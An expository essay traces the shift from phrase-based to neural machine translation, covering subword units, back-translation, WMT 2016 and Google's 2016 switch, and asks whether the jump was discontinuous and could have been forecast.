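When a network translating "Ich habe das Buch gestern gelesen" is about to write *read*, it might score *gelesen* 4 and the other five words 0, which gives *gelesen* 92% of the weight. A phrase-based decoder penalizes longer jumps more heavily, but attention has no penalty for distance. The weights work like a soft word alignment, which the network learns while learning to translate. With attention, Bahdanau and colleagues' system roughly matched phrase-based translation on English–French.

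### Rare words and untranslated text

Phrase-based systems still had two advantages, the first of which was a larger vocabulary. A neural decoder has to give a probability to every word it knows at each step, so neural systems were typically limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words and wrote an unknown-word marker in place of any other. In Sennrich's example, "The indoor temperature is very pleasant", one early network put the marker where the German for *indoor temperature* should be, and another wrote *Innenpool*, "indoor pool".

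*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) solved the problem of rare words by splitting them into pieces. It adapts a data compression method called byte pair encoding. The program first splits every word in the training text into characters and marks the end of each word. It then merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into one new symbol everywhere, and repeats this a set number of times, often tens of thousands. Common words end up whole and rare ones in several pieces. From a toy vocabulary of *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, the program learns the pieces *low* and *er*, so it can represent the unseen word *lower*. The subword network correctly translated *indoor temperature* as *Innentemperatur*, from the pieces *Innen* and *temperatur*.

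Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare words in their German training text and found that 56 were compounds like this one and 21 were names, which a system can often copy piece by piece. Subwords raised BLEU by up to 1.1 points for English–German and 1.3 for English–Russian over a network that looked up rare words in a dictionary. They also at least partly solved the old problem of unseen verb forms, since a network can build a form from a stem and an ending that appeared separately in training.

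The second advantage was the use of text in one language. A neural system learned only from sentence pairs. Adding a separate language model to the network barely helped, because the decoder is already a language model that also takes the foreign sentence as input. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) instead used machine translation to supply the missing half of each pair, a method called back-translation. To improve a German–English system, they translated 4.2 million English news sentences into German with an English–German network and added the resulting pairs to 4.2 million real ones. The German side contains errors, but the network learns to produce the English side, which people wrote.

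On the 2015 German–English test set, the network scored 26.7 without back-translation and 30.4 with it, while Edinburgh's phrase-based system scored 29.3. The network therefore led only because of back-translation. But back-translation did not use monolingual text as thoroughly as a phrase-based system could. The 4.2 million sentences were a small sample of the 118 million available, and translating a sample of similar size took about a week on one graphics processor. Even in 2019, Burlot and Yvon wrote in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* that back-translation could not take full advantage of the available text.

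### WMT 2016

Edinburgh combined these methods for the 2016 competition, as described in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016). Its basic German–English network scored 28.5, well below the 35.1 of its phrase-based system. Back-translation brought the network to 36.2, averaging the predictions of its last four saved versions to 37.5, and rescoring the best 50 candidates with networks that write the sentence from right to left to 38.6. In the other direction, English–German, the neural system scored 34.2 and the phrase-based one 28.4. Some of the other entries in that direction were:

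| System | Method | BLEU | Human rank (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | neural | 34.2 | 1 |
| MetaMind | neural | 32.3 | 2 |
| Edinburgh | statistical, with grammar | 30.6 | 3 |
| New York and Montreal | neural | 30.8 | 4 |
| PROMT | rule-based | 23.4 | 5–10 |
| Johns Hopkins | phrase-based | 28.3 | 11–12 |
| Edinburgh | phrase-based | 28.4 | 13–14 |

BLEU again underrated the rule-based system, which scored 5 points lower than the two phrase-based systems even though judges preferred it to both. Neural translation's lead over the best statistical method was smaller than the 5.8-point gap between Edinburgh's two systems, since a statistical system that used grammar came third.

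Edinburgh entered its neural system in eight directions. Among systems trained only on the official data, it was best or tied for best in all but Russian–English. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) gives the full rankings, which are more mixed. PROMT's rule-based system won English–Russian clearly. Edinburgh did not enter a neural system for Finnish, and its phrase-based system tied for first place in Finnish–English.

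The organisers also had crowd workers rate translations into English from 0 to 100, once for fluency (is it good English?) and once for adequacy (does it mean the same as the reference?). Sennrich compares the neural system with Online-B, an anonymous web service that the organisers classed as statistical. Averaged over four directions, the neural system's fluency was 13% higher and its adequacy 1% higher. In two of the four, Romanian and Russian, its adequacy was lower. Edinburgh's own phrase-based system has ratings for two of these directions:

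| Direction | Rating | Online-B | Edinburgh phrase-based | Edinburgh neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | fluency | 68.4 | 68.6 | 77.5 |
| German–English | adequacy | 72.2 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Romanian–English | fluency | 66.7 | 65.6 | 71.9 |
| Romanian–English | adequacy | 73.9 | 71.0 | 71.2 |

The neural system did better in the German figures than the 1% suggests, but fluency still improved more than adequacy. A network that mistranslates a word still tends to produce a fluent sentence. The German word *Schläger*, for example, can mean a thug or a racket. In translating a sentence about a man attacked by a thug, Edinburgh's network wrote that he "was attacked again by the racket and another male person".

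Neural systems also left some source words untranslated. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared a neural and a phrase-based German–English system that both scored 34.5 BLEU. They estimated that the neural system dropped 3,769 of 64,379 German words and the phrase-based system dropped 2,274. A phrase-based decoder must cover every source word before it finishes, whereas a neural decoder stops when it generates an end-of-sentence symbol.

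### Google's switch

Google had to translate for the public quickly and in many languages. According to Wu and colleagues, neural systems had not been good enough for this because they were slow, bad at rare words and liable to skip parts of the sentence. Google's network had eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, with attention between them, and it split words into pieces from a vocabulary of about 32,000, using a method similar to byte pair encoding. To discourage omissions, the decoder added up the attention that each foreign word received over a candidate translation and lowered the candidate's score if the total was below 1. This penalty and a correction for length together raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on a development set.

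On WMT 2014 English–French, with 36 million sentence pairs for training, single neural networks averaged 38.95 BLEU and eight networks together scored 40.35, compared with 37.0 for the best phrase-based system. On English–German, with only 5 million pairs, a single network scored 24.6, compared with 20.7 for the best phrase-based system.

Google then trained the English–French networks further with reinforcement learning, in which a network generates translations and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well, in this case on a measure similar to BLEU. Och's tuning method had the same aim, but it adjusted a dozen or so weights instead of a whole network. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating of 500 translations, on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), went from 4.46 to 4.44. Wu and colleagues note that the sample was small and the gain in BLEU modest, so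 the raters could have missed a real improvement. They still doubted the benefit enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their tests on Google's own data.

Those tests compared the new system with the phrase-based one that Google Translate was using. Google had 100 to 1,000 times as much training data for these languages as WMT provided. For each direction, people fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites:

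| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% |
| English–French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% |
| English–Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% |
| Spanish–English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% |
| French–English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% |
| Chinese–English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% |

The last column is the source of the paper's best-known claim, that the neural system made 60% fewer translation errors. The percentage comes from ratings of the translations, not a count of errors. For Chinese–English, the neural system's rating was 0.569 points higher than the phrase-based system's (4.263 − 3.694), and the human translators' rating was 0.942 points higher (4.636 − 3.694). The first difference is 60% of the second.

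This measure depends heavily on how highly the human translations were rated. French–English improved by only 0.297 points, about half as much as Chinese–English, yet its percentage is higher because the phrase-based system was already close to the human rating. If the gap is measured to a perfect score of 6 instead, the Chinese–English system closed about a quarter of it. The sentences were also fairly simple and appeared without the rest of the article. The ratings show a clear improvement in all six directions, but they are weak evidence that the system was nearly as good as a human translator.

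Training the basic English–French network took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 graphics processors, and reinforcement learning took about three more. To make translation fast enough, Google stored the network's weights as 8-bit integers, which lowered precision without reducing BLEU, and ran the network on a Google chip, the Tensor Processing Unit. Translating 6,003 sentences took 384 seconds on this chip, 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors and 3,028 seconds on a graphics processor.

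On 27 September 2016 Google announced that its website and apps were using the neural system for all Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million translations a day. On 15 November it announced the switch for translation between English and eight languages: French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. Together these made up more than a third of all requests to Google Translate.

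### Where phrase-based systems still won

Most of the world's languages have far less translated text than these eight. Koehn and Knowles trained English–Spanish systems on samples of different sizes:

| English words in the parallel corpus | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 | 30.4 |

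The neural system overtook the ordinary phrase-based one at around 15 million words of training data. With the smallest corpus, its Spanish output was unrelated to the input. It translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" as the Spanish for "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". In the same year, Östling and Tiedemann (2017), in *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages*, got acceptable translations from a modified network with only 70,000 words of training data, but found statistical systems the better choice for small corpora.

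Neural systems also had trouble with unfamiliar subjects. Koehn and Knowles trained German–English systems on one kind of text (law, medicine, computing, the Koran or film subtitles) and tested them on the other four. The phrase-based system scored higher in 17 of the 20 combinations. When trained on medical text and tested on law, it scored 10.2 and the neural system 3.9. Both scores are too low for the translations to be useful, but the systems failed differently. The phrase-based system trained on medical text translated "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") as "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously wrong. The neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", a fluent sentence that a reader who doesn't know German would have no reason to doubt.

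Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the comparison on small corpora had used networks set up for large ones. They trained German–English systems on transcripts of TED talks, starting with settings close to those of Koehn and Knowles:

| System | 100,000 words | 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.87 | 26.60 |
| Neural, original settings | 0.00 | 25.70 |
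| Neural, tuned for small corpora | 16.57 | 32.80 |

Newer network designs and training methods raised the score with 100,000 words of training data from zero to 7.2. Cutting the subword vocabulary from 14,000 to 2,000 pieces added 4.9 points, since a network cannot learn much about a piece it has seen only a few times. Randomly hiding more words and more of the network than usual during training added another 3.5. With the same settings, the neural system also beat the phrase-based system in Korean–English, by 10.37 to 6.57.

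The reply convincingly explains the worst failures. At 3.2 million words, where the original network was slightly behind, the tuned one was 6 points ahead. At 100,000 words the lead was only 0.7 points, and the phrase-based system had no extra text for its language model. Such text had added more than 5 points to the score of Koehn and Knowles's smallest system. Sennrich and Zhang argue that neural systems could by then use it too, but they did not test both systems with it. Their results also come from several years after the switch, so they do not show that choosing Moses for a small corpus in 2016 would have been a mistake.

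Closely related languages were another exception. In *The TALP-UPC System for the WMT Similar Language Task* (Biesialska, Guardia and Costa-jussà, 2019), a phrase-based system scored 64.96 for Spanish–Portuguese and a neural one 58.40, even with 4.5 million sentence pairs to train on. The two languages have similar word order, so the phrase-based system's weakness at long-distance reordering matters little. For Czech–Polish, a less similar pair, the neural system scored higher, 11.69 to 9.87.

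### Translation since the switch

The neural system in that comparison was a Transformer, a 2017 design that keeps attention but processes all the words in a sentence at once. Large language models, which learn mainly from general text rather than sentence pairs, use the same design and have since overtaken dedicated translation systems in many languages. At WMT 2025, human judges placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for most of the language pairs they assessed. In December 2025, Google announced it was bringing Gemini to text translation in Google Translate, starting with English and almost 20 other languages.

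## How abrupt the change was, and whether it could have been foreseen

### One test set, 2013–2017

BLEU scores on different test sets are not comparable, so a trend requires systems from several years to translate the same sentences. In September 2016 Sennrich charted such scores for English–German, using the WMT test set from 2013. A later talk by Sennrich adds a neural score for 2017:

| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
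|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| 2017 | – | – | 26.0 |

The syntax-based systems are also statistical, but they use grammatical structure as well as word sequences. Edinburgh built all the systems except the 2015 neural one, which came from Montréal, so the rise from 18.9 to 24.7 partly reflects a change of team. The 18.9 may also understate what neural translation could do in 2015, since Sennrich describes the Montréal entry in his own timeline as competitive at that year's WMT.

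Phrase-based scores rose by 1.2 points in three years, or 0.4 a year. In 2016 the neural system led by 3.2 points, which equals eight years of progress at that rate. But by then Edinburgh's best statistical system was the syntax-based one, which had overtaken the phrase-based system in 2015 and improved by 0.9 points a year over the whole period. The neural system led it by 2.6 points, or just under three years of progress at that rate.

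AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a more formal measure, which the research group applied to a range of technologies. It takes the progress since the last data point, converts it into years at the past rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed:

$$D = \frac{s_{\mathrm{new}} - s_{\mathrm{last}}}{r} - \Delta t$$

Here s is the score, r the average yearly rise up to the last data point, and Δt the time since then. AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if D is at least ten years and as large if it is at least a hundred. For the neural score of 2016, the answer depends on which earlier scores make up the trend:

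| Earlier trend, 2013–2015 | Points per year | Rise to 24.7 | Jump (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based systems only | 0.25 | 3.9 | 14.6 years |
| Best system of each year | 0.85 | 2.7 | 2.2 years |
| Syntax-based systems only | 1.30 | 2.7 | 1.1 years |

AI Impacts normally uses the best result known at each date, so about two years is the fairest answer. The figure of 14.6 years depends on the phrase-based score having fallen by 0.1 points in 2015. At a rate of 0.4 points a year, the same rise would equal 8.75 years of progress, which is below the threshold.

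AlexNet, the best-known breakthrough in deep learning, also fell short of a ten-year jump. In 2012 this neural network mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the ImageNet competition, while every other entry since 2010 had mislabelled at least 25%. Using the only two earlier years of data, AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates the jump at three years of progress if the trend is in the error rate itself, four if it is in the logarithm and six if it is in the reciprocal. However, AI Impacts (2015) found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of 38 measures of technology, and nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The group had deliberately looked for sudden changes, so such jumps are probably rarer in general.

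The figures for translation are rough because they come from three or four yearly scores in a single language pair, English–German. German's compounds and late verbs make it hard for phrase-based systems. Google's single networks beat the best phrase-based system by 3.9 BLEU points in English–German, but by only about 2 in English–French. A one-point gain in BLEU also doesn't always mean the same gain in quality, so "eight years of progress" in BLEU may be more or less than that to a reader.

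Human ratings offer a partial check. *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014) estimated that the best systems for seven European language pairs gained an average of 10 points between 2007 and 2012, or 2 a year. At WMT 2016, Edinburgh's German–English neural system beat its phrase-based one by 8.9 points for fluency and 4.9 for adequacy. At 2 points a year, those leads equal about four and a half years and two and a half years of progress. In Romanian–English, the adequacy lead was 0.2 points, or about a month of progress. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different texts and judges, but it also suggests a jump of a few years at most.

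### Hardware and gradual improvement

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless cites machine translation as evidence that progress is not continuous. It first argues that each fixed gain in BLEU from phrase-based systems required twice as much data, and so either twice the spending on hardware or a wait for hardware to improve. Under Moore's law, computing power doubles about every two years. At Google's 0.5 points per doubling of news text, that would give about 0.25 points a year, close to the pace at which Edinburgh's phrase-based scores rose.

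For decades, smaller transistors had also used less power, so manufacturers could increase chip speeds without overheating. When this power saving stopped, manufacturers turned to chips that do many calculations in parallel, as graphics processors do. Such chips suit neural networks much better than phrase-based decoders, because neural networks apply the same arithmetic to large blocks of numbers, while decoders constantly branch. Saphra and colleagues borrow Sara Hooker's term "hardware lottery" for cases in which the available hardware determines which method succeeds.

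On this account, the ideas existed before the hardware needed to make them practical. Researchers had proposed an encoder–decoder for translation by 1997, and Schwenk's neural language model of 2006 attracted little interest until Devlin's work in 2014. Once graphics processors made training practical, each doubling of data could also improve neural systems more than phrase-based ones. Koehn and Knowles's English–Spanish results fit this only loosely, because much of the neural system's larger gain reflects its failure on the smallest sample.

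The hardware explains well why neural translation succeeded in the 2010s and not in the 1990s, but it was not the only cause. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said in *Deep Learning Takes on Translation* (Communications of the ACM) that larger datasets and better training methods also mattered, and that "people started believing" as groups shared code and results. New hardware also does not imply a sudden jump in scores, since graphics processors improved from year to year.

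The scores from 2013 to 2016 also support a more gradual account of the change. *From Feature to Paradigm* (Costa-jussà, 2018) describes a progression from neural features inside statistical systems to an entirely neural design. By 2014, a year after the first modern neural system, a neural system had come close to the best phrase-based system in English–French. On the 2015 English–German test set, Sennrich's networks scored 23.6 without back-translation and 26.5 with it, while Edinburgh's syntax-based system scored 24.4. By 2020, Google had improved on its first neural systems by an average of 5 BLEU points, which Google Research's *Recent Advances in Google Translate* calls comparable to the gain from the switch to neural translation itself.

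The two accounts are compatible. Neural systems improved quickly for about three years, but a record of each year's best score leaves them out until they take the lead, so their rise looks sudden.

### Whether the change was disruptive

Kenny (2018), in *Sustaining Disruption?*, argues that neural translation was probably a "sustaining" technology rather than a "disruptive" one. The business scholar Clayton Christensen used "sustaining" for a technology that improves on established products by the measure their customers already use, and "disruptive" for one that does worse by that measure but attracts new customers because it is cheaper, smaller or more convenient. In its breakthrough at a 2015 competition, neural translation beat phrase-based translation in English–German by 5.3 points on BLEU, the score phrase-based researchers had used all along. Kenny adds that statistical translation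 had already begun to plateau, and that neural systems had until then needed too much computing to compete.

Statistical translation fits Christensen's description better. IBM's early statistical models were considerably worse than rule-based systems. Statistical translation later took over a market that free rule-based translation had created on the web, among people who would probably never have paid a translator.

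Kenny's account begins in 2015, so it omits the two years when neural systems scored below the best phrase-based ones. The classification still seems right, because the early networks needed more computing and their developers were trying to beat phrase-based systems at the same task, rather than offer a cheap alternative to undemanding users. This helped forecasters, who could follow the new method's progress using the score that everyone was already watching.

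### What people expected

Grace collected the impressions of several researchers in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that software for most vision and language tasks reaches a plateau well below human ability, after which improvement is slow and difficult. In machine translation, he said, researchers extracted every pattern they could from huge parallel corpora and then tuned heavily, with diminishing returns. He recalled a researcher who had reached a BLEU score of about 0.37 when the competition had 0.35. Davis was unimpressed, but a colleague who knew the field told him that 2 points were really hard to gain.

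A few pages later, Grace quotes an email in which LeCun credits AlexNet's victory to a very efficient program for graphics processors, which could train the network in about a week on a single machine. So by 2013 one report described the plateau well and included an example of the technology that would end it, but nothing in the report applied that technology to translation.

In a talk in June 2015, Koehn listed three ways to improve machine translation: more data, better linguistically motivated models and better machine learning. Judging by Edinburgh's scores that year, the linguistic models looked the most promising, since its syntax-based system had just gained 1.8 points. The next year that system gained only 0.1.

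Some researchers still had doubts after Google's switch. Salim Roukos of IBM, one of the inventors of BLEU, told Communications of the ACM in 2017 that translation had improved less than speech and image recognition, and that "the jury is still out". Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, suspected that the networks learned only a shallow mapping of words and short phrases between languages, and thought that knowledge of linguistics would still help. Victor Mair, a professor of Chinese, found Google's new system "really pretty good" but suspected that it would never get some things right.

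Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, found no clear trend in BLEU scores. Between 2008 and 2012, the top score in NIST's contest fell from 0.48 to about 0.40 for Arabic–English and rose from 0.30 to about 0.32 for Chinese–English. Google's neural system scored 0.404 for English–French and 0.263 for English–German. Constantin concluded that it was unclear whether neural networks improved BLEU scores.

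These scores come from different languages and texts, so they could not have shown a trend even if there was one. The relevant comparison was already available, since Google's networks had beaten the best phrase-based systems on the same test sets, and human raters had also preferred the networks' translations.

Another objection is that a score with an upper limit makes progress look slower as systems approach that limit. Constantin accepted this for image recognition in a note added later. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and errors plotted on a logarithmic scale fell roughly steadily from 2010 to 2016, apart from a sharper drop in 2012. The practical limit for BLEU is unknown. Constantin also speculated that deep learning might suit images and sound better than symbols, but it has since worked very well for language in large language models.

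Researchers who gave dates did better. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of the 1,634 researchers who had published at two major AI conferences in 2015. The respondents forecast that in 2024 machines would translate about as well as a person fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, for most types of text and most popular languages. *The Impact of Advances in Neural and Statistical MT* (DeCamp, 2018) quotes this standard and asks what it means and what it implies for work that requires a skilled translator.

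The forecast looks about right. In March 2025, the University of Edinburgh's *Future of AI* described translation between languages such as English and Spanish as often flawless, though it still found serious errors in many other languages. It also quoted the conclusion of the 2024 edition of the largest yearly evaluation, that "MT is not solved yet". Solving MT is a much higher standard than matching an untrained bilingual's work in popular languages, which the best systems had plausibly done by then.

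### What a forecaster could have used

The simplest forecast extends the trend in the best scores so far. Edinburgh's best English–German score rose from 20.3 in 2013 to 20.9 in 2014, which would give 22.1 in 2016 if the trend continued. Its best statistical system scored exactly that in 2016, but the neural system scored 2.6 points more. Including the 2015 result raises the forecast to about 22.9, still 1.8 points below the neural system's score. The trend was a good guide to how the existing method would perform, but it could not be used to predict the scores of a different method.

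Looking for the fastest-improving challenger would have worked no better on this test set. Neural translation had only one score by 2015, so its rate of improvement could not be calculated. The challenger with a measurable trend was syntax-based translation, which had gained 1.3 points a year since 2013. Extending that trend gives 23.3 for 2016, 1.2 points more than it achieved. English–French results were a better clue, because neural translation was already close to the best phrase-based system by the end of 2014, despite having had little development. That was roughly a year before neural systems began to win in English–German.

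The growth of computing was a much earlier but vaguer signal. Discover's *AI Machines Have Beaten Moore's Law Over the Last Decade* reports an estimate that the computing used to train AI systems doubled every 17 to 29 months between 1959 and 2010. At that pace, it would have grown between 100-fold and 2,500-fold from 1997 to 2013, the years between the early encoder–decoder and its revival. Such growth makes it worth retrying old ideas that once needed too much computing, but a forecaster could not have inferred from it which ideas would work or how much computing translation would need.

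By the end of 2014, forecasters had more evidence. Neural networks had brought abrupt gains in speech recognition in 2011 and image recognition in 2012, both with the help of cheaper computing, and the English–French results suggested that translation might be next. A forecaster could reasonably have given neural systems a good chance of taking the lead within a few years, but would have found it much harder to justify predicting that they would lead by 3 points in English–German by 2016, or that Google would begin replacing its phrase-based system that year.
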